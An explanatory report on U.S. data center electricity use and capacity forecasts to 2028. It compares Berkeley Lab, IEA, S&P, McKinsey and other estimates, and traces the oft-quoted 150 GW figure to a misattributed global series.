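# U.S. Data Center Electricity Demand from 2024 to 2028, and Whether Power Limits AI More Than Algorithms

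## Energy, power, capacity and compute

A data center is a building, or group of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. U.S. data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, 4.4% of the national total, and their capacity will be near 150 gigawatts by 2028, according to one widely quoted forecast. Many people in government, energy policy and the AI industry conclude from numbers like these that power supply now limits AI more than algorithms do. Others argue that companies can buy the power, that chips or money will run short first, or that better algorithms drive progress.

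The estimate for 2023 comes from *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), published by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), which produces the federal figures on data center electricity. The 176 in that estimate is an amount of energy, while the 150 is a capacity to draw power. Converting one to the other takes a little arithmetic and one assumption, and the assumption matters more.

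### Energy and power

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity at a given moment, and energy is the amount it uses over time. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts of power and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is one trillion watt-hours of energy, so equipment that drew a steady 1 GW through all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 TWh. A customer's load is the power it draws. Fuel costs depend on the energy used, but wires, transformers and power plants have to be big enough for the highest load, even if it comes on one hot afternoon a year.

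U.S. data centers used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023, an average load of about 20 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. Their capacity was larger because data centers do not run at full power all year. Berkeley Lab assumes that they use about 50% of capacity on average, so 20 GW of load implies about 40 GW of capacity. At the same rate, 150 GW of capacity would mean 75 GW of average load, or about 657 TWh a year. Mistaking the 150 GW for average load would double the estimate to 1,314 TWh, roughly a third of all the electricity the country used in 2023.

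Capacity is easy to confuse with average load. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi et al.) projects that data centers will use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, which is an average load of 37 to 66 GW. Assuming 50% utilization, the report converts that range to 74 to 132 GW and calls it "total power demand", although these figures are capacity.

### Three sizes for one data center

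A percentage of capacity also needs a definition of capacity. The industry uses at least two, and both differ from average load. IT capacity is the largest load of computing equipment that a data center can power. Interconnection capacity is the most power the data center may draw from the grid under its connection agreement. It has to cover cooling as well and usually includes a margin.

Correct power figures for the same data center can differ because they may refer to its IT capacity, the most the whole facility can draw, or its average use. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle equips for OpenAI, is an example. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives it an IT capacity of about 824 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt). Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and chip counts.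 Cooling and other overhead add to the IT load. At the ratio of total power to IT power that Epoch AI uses in its records for the site, 1.4, the whole facility can draw about 1,150 MW, close to the 1.2 GW that Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* gives for the planned campus. If the grid supplied all the power, the connection would have to be about that large. Epoch AI estimates that big AI sites consume on average 60 to 80% of what the facility can draw, which for Abilene would be roughly 700 to 900 MW.

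A site's capacity also depends on the date. In March 2026, Epoch AI counted two of the eight buildings at Abilene as operational, with a combined IT capacity of 206 MW. The site also has its own gas turbines, ten by Grid Status's count, with a combined output of 368 MW, so the power the campus can use differs from the power it needs from the grid.

The 50% figure is not very solid. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) apply it to interconnection capacity in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Berkeley Lab's update of the 2024 study, but concede that the true figure "is not well documented". They use a number near half because operators keep spare equipment in case of failures and take parts of a site down for maintenance.

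*Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, compares the metered load of 54 sites on Texas's main grid with each site's approved connection. Peaks climbed for a year or two, then levelled off at 40 to 50% of the approved figure. On an average day, the sites reached only about 20% in their first 1,000 days of operation and 30% after five and a half years. These curves are based on sites with at least four and a half years of operation, which opened before the AI boom, and the 54 include 13 cryptocurrency mines and only six AI facilities. For older sites, 50% therefore looks generous, if anything, but the Texas data show little about new AI campuses.

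*Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a consultancy study funded by a data center company, gives a much higher figure for data centers, 80 to 90%, compared with 30 to 40% for homes. These are load factors, which divide average load by the customer's own peak rather than by the load its connection agreement allows. They do not contradict the Texas readings, because a site that peaks at 45% of its connection and averages 85% of that peak has an average load of 38% of its connection.

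Energy use can change even when capacity does not. In Smith and colleagues' projections for 2030, data centers with 148 GW of interconnection capacity use 649 TWh in the central case. The same equipment and connections use 782 TWh if the servers that answer users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle, which raises utilization of that capacity from 50% to about 60%. In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a set of slides on the study of the same name, Smith (2025) had already warned that a facility's advertised capacity may not relate to its peak load or to any other value that could be used to calculate its energy use. Converting between GW and TWh is tolerable for a whole country but risky for a single site.

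### From the power plant to the chip

Transformers beside a power plant raise the voltage of its electricity because high-voltage lines lose less energy over long distances. Transmission lines carry the electricity to substations, where other transformers lower the voltage. Local distribution networks then deliver it to homes and most businesses. A very large data center may bypass the distribution network. The developers at Abilene built a substation on the site and connected it to a nearby 345-kilovolt transmission network.

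As electricity moves through a data center, its voltage falls and its current rises. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the path. Electricity from the grid passes through transformers and uninterruptible power supplies, which are batteries that carry the load until backup generators start. It then reaches server racks, which conventionally run on 48 volts, and finally chips that need less than one volt. Racks now use so much power that this design is near its limit. A 1 MW rack would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts, so engineers are moving to 800 volts inside the rack.

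When people say a region has "no power", they may mean that it has too few power plants, that it has enough plants but a transmission line is full, or that a finished building lacks a transformer. These problems have different remedies and take different amounts of time to fix.

Some of the electricity that enters a data center runs chillers, pumps and fans or is lost as heat in the power equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead. It is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. Smith and colleagues estimate a national average of 1.45 for 2024, down from 1.55 in 2018. At 1.45, about 31% of the electricity goes to something other than computing equipment. Facilities that serve AI average about 1.15. These figures are annual averages. To estimate the most power a site can draw, Epoch AI uses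 a "peak PUE" at full operation, by default about 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

PUE counts all the power a server draws as computing power, but an AI server contains much more than its accelerators, the chips specialized for AI work, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. For one recent Nvidia design, Epoch AI estimates that the servers draw 1.53 times as much power as their GPUs. Including switches and other computing equipment multiplies that figure by 1.14, and including cooling and losses multiplies it by another 1.4. At peak, the site therefore draws about 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, which means about 41% of the power entering the site reaches them.

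### What the electricity buys

In training, software builds a model from data by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Thousands of accelerators may work in sync on a single job. Such a cluster is busy most of the time, and Smith and colleagues assume that training servers average 80% of their maximum computing rate over a year.

Inference is the running of a finished model for its users. Operators need enough servers for the busiest hour, so much of the equipment is underused the rest of the time. Smith and colleagues assume average utilization of only 20% by 2030, a figure that comes from industry experts and has not been confirmed by measurements. In their model, an idle AI server still draws about a fifth of its rated power. If a busy server drew its full rating, a server at 80% utilization would average 84% of that rating, and one at 20%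 would average 36%. Berkeley Lab estimates that training accounted for about 35% of the power AI servers drew in 2024 and expects its share to be roughly 20% in 2030. If that is right, more of the country's AI capacity will consist of inference servers, which need a large power connection but on average use well below its full capacity.

Compute is the amount of calculation available for, or spent on, building and running AI. The training compute of the leading models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Electricity does not buy compute at a fixed rate. Epoch AI expresses each site's compute as a number of H100s, an older Nvidia accelerator. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT capacity and the compute of 818,000 H100s. Abilene has only 824 MW but the compute of 1,019,000. Per megawatt,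 the Texas site gets more than half as much calculation again, because it holds different chips. (Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the real gap could be a good deal smaller or larger.)

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same capability with less compute. If a new training method halves the compute needed for a given result, the same megawatts can produce that result in half the time, or a better one in the same time. Better chips do more calculations per unit of electricity, whatever the method. Neither improvement necessarily reduces total electricity use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* attributes AI's energy demand to three simultaneous changes: better efficiency, rising use, and new capabilities that enable far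 more energy-intensive uses.

### When an input is the binding constraint

Electricity is necessary for AI, as are chips, data and cooling. As the IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, put it in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, "There is no AI without energy." But a necessary input can still be plentiful. Electricity is the binding constraint only if its shortage limits the pace of AI progress, so that a little more electricity would speed AI more than a little more of any other input. Testing this means estimating how much faster AI would advance if one input increased slightly while everything else stayed fixed, then repeating the estimate for each of the other inputs.

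Chips and power are complements, and a given site will usually be short of one or the other. Suppose a company has enough accelerators to use 600 MW, but its site can supply only 500 MW. One more megawatt would bring idle chips into use, adding the compute of about 1,200 H100s at Abilene's ratio, while more chips would add no compute. If the site could supply 600 MW and the chips could use only 500 MW, the company would need more chips to add compute.

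Better algorithms can partly replace compute. A company that has run out of power can still improve its AI if its researchers find a method that needs less power. Showing that power is scarcer than chips therefore does not show that power limits AI more than algorithms do.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published versions of both claims. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats as a premise that electricity is "the most acutely binding constraint" on expanding U.S. computational capacity. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling* extends the claim from compute to AI progress. Under the proposed law, AI capability scales with growth in available power multiplied by innovation across hardware, software, networking and operations.

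If capability equals power times innovation, a 1% increase in either one raises capability by 1%, so this formula alone is not evidence that power is the tighter limit. Establishing that would require evidence from grids and laboratories that the next 1% of power is harder to obtain than the next 1% of innovation.

Whether chips or power is the tighter limit may depend on the company, the place and the year. One company can have chips in storage while another has a powered building with no chips to put in it. Song and colleagues list a lead time of seven years for connecting a new data center in Virginia and two and a half years in Dallas. A shortage of chips can also ease while a shortage of electrical transformers gets worse. For their 2026 update, Smith and colleagues consulted analysts at the market research firm IDC, who described the accelerator market as short of die, the pieces of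 silicon inside each chip. CSIS's premise about power could still have held in Virginia that same month.

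## How much electricity U.S. data centers use

U.S. data centers used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023, according to the Berkeley Lab report that Shehabi and colleagues published in December 2024. The accompanying U.S. Department of Energy press release, *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024), confirms that this figure is for 2023. In 2024, data centers used 192 TWh, or 4.7% of U.S. electricity, according to the update that Smith and colleagues published in June 2026.

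The update also slightly lowers the estimates for earlier years. Smith and colleagues report growth of 14% from 2023 to 2024, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023, down from the earlier estimate of 176 TWh. Most of the revision is because market analysts had cut their counts of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024, and Berkeley Lab now assumes that inference servers are less busy than it previously thought. Comparing the old 2023 estimate with the new 2024 estimate of 192 TWh understates growth at 9%, because the two estimates come from different versions of the model.

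Growth in data center electricity use speeds up after 2024, to 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026. These rates imply roughly 234 TWh in 2025 and 302 TWh in 2026, or average loads of 27 and 34 GW. Berkeley Lab's shipment data end with the third quarter of 2025, so the 2025 figure is partly a projection. The 2026 figure depends much more on forecasts of companies' purchases, although many of the servers it counts were already running.

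U.S. data centers' electricity use held steady at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, even as they did far more computing. Companies were moving their work from their own server rooms to large shared facilities, which needed less cooling per server and kept the servers busier. Electricity use began to climb in 2017, when the number of servers started growing again and GPUs became common enough to add noticeably to the total.

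### Counting machines instead of reading meters

Berkeley Lab estimates U.S. data center electricity use from the bottom up because no one has meter readings for all the facilities. It estimates how many machines are running and how much power each one draws, then adds up the results. A top-down estimate starts from recorded totals, such as electricity use reported by operators or governments, but few such totals exist. Shehabi and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies in which only one relied entirely on the top-down approach.

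The first input is shipment data, which Berkeley Lab buys from IDC. IDC's analysts put U.S. shipments in 2024 at 5.9 million servers and just over 7 million AI accelerators. About 73% of the accelerators were GPUs, and the rest were custom chips such as Google's TPUs. The analysts calculate the number of accelerators by dividing estimated sales revenue by an estimated average price, because no one counts the chips directly.

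Custom chips are the hardest to count, since their makers report revenue in bulk and the companies that use them rarely disclose numbers. IDC has only a worldwide total, and Smith and colleagues assign all of it to the United States. Google also rents out TPUs in the Netherlands and Taiwan, so this probably makes the U.S. estimate too high, though no one knows by how much. Omdia, another research firm, has a much higher worldwide count, but it may include chips unrelated to AI.

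The model then sorts the accelerators into servers and assigns each server a fixed lifetime, which is five years for servers with accelerators and now 5.7 years for conventional servers. The number of servers in operation, called the installed base, is the previous year's number plus new shipments minus the servers that have reached the end of their lifetime. On these assumptions, the United States had 30.9 million servers in 2024, of which 4.2 million had accelerators.

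Estimates of how long AI chips last vary, and five years is a middle value. Smith and colleagues cite one report of GPUs lasting only one to three years and another in which Google describes eight-year-old TPUs as fully used. If the average were four years, fewer old machines would still be running, and Smith and colleagues' estimate for 2030 would fall by 9%.

A server's rated power is the maximum on its specification sheet, the sum of what every component could draw at once. Servers rarely draw that much. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts (kW, thousands of watts). Shehabi and colleagues at Berkeley Lab combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with public test results for nine training jobs on such servers. Average power per server ranged from 4.6 kW for an image-recognition model to 7.8 kW for a language model, and no reading exceeded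 8.8 kW. They estimated that a working AI server draws 70% of its rated power. For an idle server they used 20%, rounded from the roughly 18% measured at Brookhaven.

The model combines the two power levels with the server's utilization, its average share of its maximum computing rate:

average power = (operating power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

The H100 server draws 7.14 kW when operating, which is 70% of 10.2 kW, and 2.04 kW when idle. At a training server's 80% utilization, it averages 7.14 × 0.8 + 2.04 × 0.2 = 6.12 kW, or 53.6 megawatt-hours over the 8,760 hours in a year. Multiplying by the average PUE of AI facilities, a little under 1.15, brings the total to about 61 megawatt-hours a year.

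Berkeley Lab repeats this for every type of server, adds storage and networking equipment, and applies a PUE for each type of facility. The PUEs come from cooling-system simulations that use records from 965 weather stations. The simulations assume that the equipment runs as designed, which Shehabi and colleagues concede is rare. In some data centers, for example, one air conditioner humidifies the air while another dries it. Shehabi and colleagues adjusted the results to match the PUEs that operators report, which reduces but does not eliminate the error.

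Berkeley Lab's 2016 study assumed that the power of the largest servers would keep growing by 7% a year, reaching 20 kW by 2020. The most powerful servers on the market now draw about 10 kW. Although there were never many of these servers, the error noticeably raised the study's estimate of national electricity use.

### Why inference is the weak point

The same H100 server gives very different results when running inference, depending on two numbers for which there is little evidence. The table applies the formula to several pairs of assumptions, all with operating power at 70% of the rating.

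| Assumption | Utilization | Idle power, share of rating | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 20% | 6.1 kW |
| Inference, 2024 report | 40% | 20% | 4.1 kW |
| Inference, 2026 update (value for 2030) | 20% | 20% | 3.1 kW |
| Inference, high case in the update | 30% | 30% | 4.3 kW |
| Inference, industry experts' guess for idle power | 20% | 50% | 5.5 kW |

Halving a server's utilization from 40% to 20% halves its work but cuts its electricity use by only a quarter, because the server still draws power when idle. At 20% utilization, it uses more than half of its electricity while idle. An error in estimated idle power therefore matters even more for inference than for training.

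The 20% figure for idle power comes from laboratory measurements of a server. Industry experts told Berkeley Lab that commercial operators may change the power settings to make servers respond faster, and suggested that idle power could reach 50% of rated power. A hardware architect at a large chip manufacturer confirmed the 20% figure, but did not confirm that it still holds when customers run the servers. If idle power does reach 50%, the server in the example would use 80% more electricity for the same work than the update assumes.

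The evidence on utilization is even thinner, because both the original 40% estimate and the 20% that replaced it came only from conversations with people in the industry. The need to build for the busiest hour is a sensible reason to expect low utilization, but it isn't enough to determine whether utilization is 10% or 30%.

Raising both numbers to 30% increased Smith and colleagues' estimate for 2030 by 21%, the largest effect of any single change they tried. Cutting accelerator shipments by 15% lowered the estimate by 11%, and counting 15% more custom chips raised it by 2%.

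This problem affects the estimates for recent years less, because AI servers were still a minority of the load. In 2023, by the original estimate, servers used nearly 100 of the 176 TWh. AI servers used more than 40 TWh of that, up from less than 2 TWh in 2017, and conventional servers used nearly 60. Storage used another 16 TWh, and most of the rest went to cooling and power losses. Including its share of cooling, AI used roughly a quarter of all data center electricity, and the later revision does not change that share much.

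Inference used nearly 60% of AI servers' electricity in 2023. If inference servers actually drew 40% more power than Berkeley Lab assumed, the national total for that year would rise by about 11 TWh, or 6%. That error is tolerable, but it would grow as AI takes up more of the load. According to the IEA, electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by 50% worldwide in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centers.

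AI caused only part of the past decade's growth in data center electricity use. Conventional servers doubled their use between 2014 and 2023, adding almost 30 TWh.

### Why other counts differ

The IEA puts worldwide data center use at 485 TWh in 2025. Growth of 17% that year implies about 415 TWh in 2024. *Data Crunch*, a report by the advocacy group Center for Biological Diversity, gives the U.S. share for 2024 as 45%. That implies U.S. use of about 187 TWh, very close to Berkeley Lab's estimate of 192 TWh. This match is weak confirmation because Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own, so both estimates could contain the same mistakes.

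S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives 366 TWh for 2025, far more than the 234 TWh implied by Berkeley Lab's growth rates. 451 Research, S&P's research group, forecast the 366 TWh rather than measuring it. Cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab leaves out, probably explains part of the gap. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that the grid supplied 64.4 GW to data centers in 2025. That figure includes crypto mines along with hyperscale and leased sites.

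Assumptions about utilization may explain more of the gap. If the 64.4 GW and the 366 TWh cover the same sites, those sites draw 65% of that power on average. They would use 282 TWh at the 50% utilization rate that Berkeley Lab applies to interconnection capacity. This comparison is rough because the two organizations may define a gigawatt of data center demand differently.

National electricity demand offers a partial check on Berkeley Lab's growth rate, which implies that data center demand rose by 42 TWh in 2025. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) puts national demand that year at 4,195 TWh, according to Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that U.S. demand grew by 2% in 2025 and that data centers were responsible for around half of the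 increase. Growth of 2% is about 82 TWh, so data centers added about 41 TWh.

Some of that agreement is luck, since "around half" of a rounded 2% could be about 30 to 55 TWh. S&P's figures fit less well. Its count of grid power rose by 25% in 2025. If data centers' electricity use rose at the same rate, to 366 TWh, they added 73 TWh, or nearly 90% of the country's growth. Berkeley Lab's range therefore looks like the better guide to data centers alone, and S&P's figures may be closer to the combined load of data centers and crypto mines.

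The lowest figure in circulation is 82 TWh, from *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a Harvard-led study by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. It covers only hyperscale data centers, the largest class, which companies such as Amazon and Google own or lease. Guidi and colleagues started with a commercial list of 675 such sites, matched addresses to building outlines, checked the buildings in satellite and aerial images, and kept the 403 whose floor area they could establish. The list gave a power capacity for 397 of these, and they estimated capacity for the other six from floor area, climate and region.

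Satellite images can confirm that a building exists but don't measure its electricity use, so Guidi and colleagues estimated it by multiplying each site's capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year and by 0.58, the share of capacity they assume a site draws on average. The 403 sites have a combined capacity of about 16 GW, which gives 82 TWh for the twelve months from May 2024 to April 2025. Varying the share from 0.48 to 0.70 gives a range of 68 to 99 TWh. The 0.58 figure comes from engineering models, one of them built with Berkeley Lab's parameters, rather than from meter readings.

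Guidi and colleagues compare their 82 TWh with the IEA's figure of roughly 200 TWh for all U.S. data centers in 2024. About 120 TWh of that would belong to hyperscale sites, so the 403 sites would account for about two-thirds of hyperscale use. The 82 TWh is too low as a hyperscale total because it leaves out some sites, but Guidi and colleagues decline to call it a minimum, since 0.58 could be too high. The estimate is also out of date. Edwards (2026), in *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, quotes Guidi as saying that use could already be substantially larger.

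An earlier Harvard study, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), found that 2,132 data centers of every kind used more than 4% of U.S. electricity, close to Berkeley Lab's estimate. Two estimates for 2025 are slightly higher than Berkeley Lab's. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, an economics paper on pollution, reports that about 2,800 facilities used roughly 250 TWh. Storrow (2026), in *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*, cites a figure of 256 TWh from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank.

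| Estimate | Period | Coverage | TWh | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidi and colleagues | May 2024 to April 2025 | 403 hyperscale sites | 82 | 9 GW |
| IEA, at a 45% U.S. share | 2024 | All data centers | about 187 | 21 GW |
| Smith and colleagues | 2024 | All except crypto mines | 192 | 22 GW |
| Smith and colleagues | 2025, partly projected | All except crypto mines | about 234 | 27 GW |
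| *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* | 2025 | About 2,800 sites | about 250 | 29 GW |
| International Data Center Authority, via Storrow | 2025 | U.S. data centers | 256 | 29 GW |
| S&P Global | 2025, forecast | Probably includes crypto mines | 366 | 42 GW |

Apart from S&P's, the national estimates for 2025 lie between 234 and 256 TWh, or about 6% of U.S. electricity.

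Utilities have meter readings that would settle much of the disagreement. But federal surveys of utilities generally sort sales only into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, as Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026) explains. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wrote to the EIA to press for mandatory reporting by data centers. A permitting bill in the Senate would direct the agency to measure their electricity use.

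### Virginia, Oregon and Texas

Virginia ranks first by every measure. Guidi and colleagues attribute 21 TWh to its 142 hyperscale sites, about a quarter of their national total. Oregon follows with 11 TWh, Ohio with 9 and Iowa with 7. Together, the four states account for more than half of the electricity in the study. Texas is fifth, with 4.6 TWh.

S&P Global (2025) ranked Texas second, forecasting 2025 grid demand from data centers at 12.1 GW in Virginia, 9.7 GW in Texas and a little over 4 GW in Oregon. This ranking differs from that of Guidi and colleagues because crypto mines and leased sites lead demand in Texas, and their study excludes crypto mines and includes leased sites only if they serve hyperscale tenants. Their study period also ended in April 2025, and demand in Texas has grown quickly since. In May 2026, S&P projected that it would reach 13.5 GW in 2026, up 36% in a year.

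The two sources are hard to reconcile even for Virginia. Hyperscale use of 21 TWh is an average load of 2.4 GW, a fifth of S&P's 12.1 GW. Leased sites and the hyperscale sites that the Harvard team could not verify explain some of the difference, and S&P's gigawatts are probably closer to peak demand than to average load. Sales figures from Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, also suggest that the Harvard count misses a lot. The 142 sites used the equivalent of 15.5% of the electricity sold in Virginia in 2024, while Dominion estimates that data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. (Dominion does not serve the whole state, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.)

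Relative to the size of the state, Oregon's data center load is larger than Virginia's. The hyperscale sites in the Harvard study used the equivalent of 18.6% of Oregon's electricity sales in 2024 and 13.1% of Iowa's. In Texas, which uses about 475 TWh a year, the share was about 1%. The national average of 6% is therefore a poor guide to the strain on any particular grid. Analysts working for the state of Oregon estimate that data centers of all kinds grew from about 3% of the state's electricity use in 2015 to about 23% in 2025, and that they were associated with 96% of the growth in its electricity sales after 2020.

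## Forecasts for 2028 and the source of the 150 GW figure

Bloom Energy's *2026 Data Center Power Report* (2026) is the source of the erroneous forecast that U.S. data centers will have about 150 GW of capacity in 2028. The number comes from a global series by the consultancy McKinsey. U.S. forecasts imply roughly 75 to 120 GW in 2028, depending on the forecaster and the definition of capacity, and reach 150 GW between 2029 and the early 2030s.

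### Berkeley Lab's forecasts

In 2024, Berkeley Lab forecast that U.S. data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 (74 to 132 GW of interconnection capacity), or 6.7 to 12% of the country's expected electricity use. Shehabi and colleagues gave no central value. They calculated the ends of the range by setting all the uncertain inputs to their lowest values or all to their highest, so the range doesn't indicate which outcomes are more likely.

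The central forecast in the 2026 update by Smith and colleagues, called the reference case, is that U.S. data centers will use 464 TWh in 2028. That is an average load of 53 GW, which converts to about 106 GW of interconnection capacity. In the reference case, capacity doesn't reach 148 GW until 2030, when data centers use 649 TWh, or 11.8% of U.S. electricity. A capacity of 150 GW implies 657 TWh, which is 42% more than the reference case for 2028.

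The forecast starts from equipment companies are expected to buy. IDC expects annual U.S. shipments of accelerators to grow from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. Its analysts have firm information from orders for only six months to two years ahead, so the numbers for 2028 depend on judgments about chips whose price and design are still unsettled. IDC therefore counts future high-end GPUs as equivalents of one current Nvidia model, the B300. It has cut its forecast of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half since Berkeley Lab's first report, while its forecast of sales revenue rose sharply during 2025. Buyers are moving to fewer chips that cost more and draw more power.

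Smith and colleagues changed one assumption at a time to see how far the total for 2030 would move, then combined the changes.

| Case | Electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|
| All low assumptions together | 521 TWh |
| 15% fewer accelerators | 578 TWh |
| Accelerators last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
| Reference case | 649 TWh |
| 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh |
| Inference servers busier, with higher idle power | 782 TWh |
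| All high assumptions together | 843 TWh |

The two combined cases also assume wider ranges for how long accelerators last and how busy training servers are. Smith and colleagues describe these cases as a stress test because the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. With 15% fewer accelerators, capacity in 2030 would be about 132 GW.

None of the cases includes a shortage of electricity. Smith and colleagues assume that current trends in supply chains, regulation and the grid will continue, because they think the available data could not support any other assumption. In effect, their model assumes that every server IDC expects companies to buy will have a building and power. If some of those servers sit in warehouses or go abroad, actual use will be lower than the forecast. The 464 TWh figure therefore estimates how much electricity the expected equipment would use,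 but does not show whether the grid will be able to supply it.

### Where the 150 GW came from

Bloom Energy's January 2026 report puts "total U.S. IT load capacity" at about 80 GW in 2025 and about 150 GW in 2028. Bloom sells fuel cells that generate electricity at a customer's site, so it benefits when developers expect a long wait for a grid connection. News outlets repeated the claim, including Semafor in *US data center load set to double by 2028, report finds* (2026). Bloom's companion article, *Onsite Power, New Geographies Will Dominate Data Center Market by 2028*, gives more exact figures of 82 GW and 153 GW and credits them to McKinsey, but does not say which country they cover.

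The sentence in the report cites two McKinsey articles in its footnotes. One, *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs*, forecasts that U.S. demand will rise from 25 GW in 2024 to more than 80 GW in 2030. Bloom gives 80 GW as the U.S. figure for five years earlier. The same article forecasts world demand of about 220 GW in 2030.

The other footnote cites an article with a U.S. forecast in terawatt-hours, which McKinsey's *AI's power binge* reproduces. The forecast is 224 TWh for 2025 and 450 TWh for 2028, within about 5% of Berkeley Lab's 234 and 464. At 50% utilization, 450 TWh implies 103 GW of capacity, about a third less than the 150 GW the article is cited to support.

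The 82 GW figure appears in McKinsey's *Data center demands*, a chart in which estimated *global* demand for data center capacity rises from 82 GW in 2025 to 219 GW in 2030. McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* divides the same 2025 total into 38.3 GW for ordinary computing, 20.9 GW for AI inference and 23.1 GW for AI training. *The GenAI Big Bang*, a set of slides by the industry analyst Berry (2026), includes a copy of the chart with the years in between. The three parts for 2028 are 50.2, 56.3 and 46.1 GW, which add up to 152.6 GW and round to Bloom's 153.

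A separate chart from the law firm White & Case, *Estimated global data centre capacity demand* (2025), is consistent with this. Based on data from McKinsey and the property company CBRE, it puts 2028 demand at 45 to 55 GW in Asia and the Pacific and 90 to 100 GW in the rest of the world. The global total is therefore 135 to 155 GW, with about a third of it in Asia and the Pacific.

The series is global, but Bloom presented it as U.S. capacity. In the article that gives the breakdown for 2025, McKinsey's U.S. figures are at least 30 GW in 2025 and at least 90 GW in 2030. Growth at a constant annual rate between those figures would give about 58 GW in 2028. McKinsey has since raised its forecast. *Powering AI*, its 2026 article, forecasts that U.S. demand for IT capacity will grow by about 27% a year to 121 GW in 2030, which implies 75 GW in 2028, half of Bloom's figure.

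The error probably affects Bloom Energy's state figures too. Bloom projects that Texas will pass 40 GW by 2028, "nearly 30%" of the national total. The market shares come from the data firm DC Byte and may well be right, but 30% of 106 GW is only about 32 GW. To pass 40 GW, the state's total would have to triple in two years from the 13.5 GW that S&P Global (2026) forecasts for 2026.

### Could there have been 80 GW in 2025?

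Berkeley Lab's estimate of 234 TWh for 2025 implies about 53 GW of interconnection capacity at 50% utilization. On its own, this is weak evidence against 80 GW, because nobody knows the utilization rate well. At 33% utilization, the estimate would imply about 80 GW, and the older Texas sites that Rosenberg and colleagues studied drew an average of about 30% of their approved capacity.

But Bloom's figure is for IT capacity, which excludes cooling and the margin in a grid connection, and direct counts of IT capacity are much lower. In early 2025, 23 GW was in operation and another 48 GW was under construction or committed, according to a factbook by the research firm BloombergNEF and the Business Council for Sustainable Energy, cited in S&P Global (2026). Even if all those projects had opened by December, the total would have been only 71 GW.

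Other counts are higher than 23 GW but well below 80 GW. BloombergNEF itself put installed capacity at just over 47 GW at the end of 2025, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Nine months of construction could hardly have doubled the total, so BloombergNEF's two counts probably cover different things. In autumn 2025, S&P Global forecast a higher figure for that year, 61.8 GW of grid power, but its forecast also covers cryptocurrency mines.

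### Forecasts based on projects and on chips

*Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) describes two BloombergNEF forecasts, one based on construction projects and one on chip sales. For the base forecast, analysts track announced data centers and judge how much of that capacity will open and when. They expect 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. If capacity grows at a steady rate from 47 GW at the end of 2025, it would be about 82 GW in 2028, so the country would reach Bloom's starting point three years late.

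The other path is based on Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast of AI chip sales and assumes that nothing else limits the chips' deployment. Those chips would need 325 GW of added power capacity worldwide from 2023 to 2033, of which BloombergNEF assigns 207 GW to the United States. Utility Dive puts the chip path at about 160 GW in 2030 and reports a 42 GW gap between the two paths that year. The gap is 63 GW by 2033.

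BloombergNEF attributes the gap to energy constraints and adds that the real gap is larger, since the chip path counts only AI servers. The evidence for a power shortage is weaker than this suggests, because the gap could also shrink without new power plants. BloombergNEF's list of what could close it includes companies buying fewer chips than expected, sending more of them abroad, and using new chips to replace old ones in buildings that already have power.

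The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, also bases its forecast on data center projects. In *Powering Intelligence*, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues forecast 56–132 GW of IT capacity in 2030, compared with 35–44 GW in 2024, and electricity use of 380–790 TWh in 2030. These totals include cryptocurrency mining.

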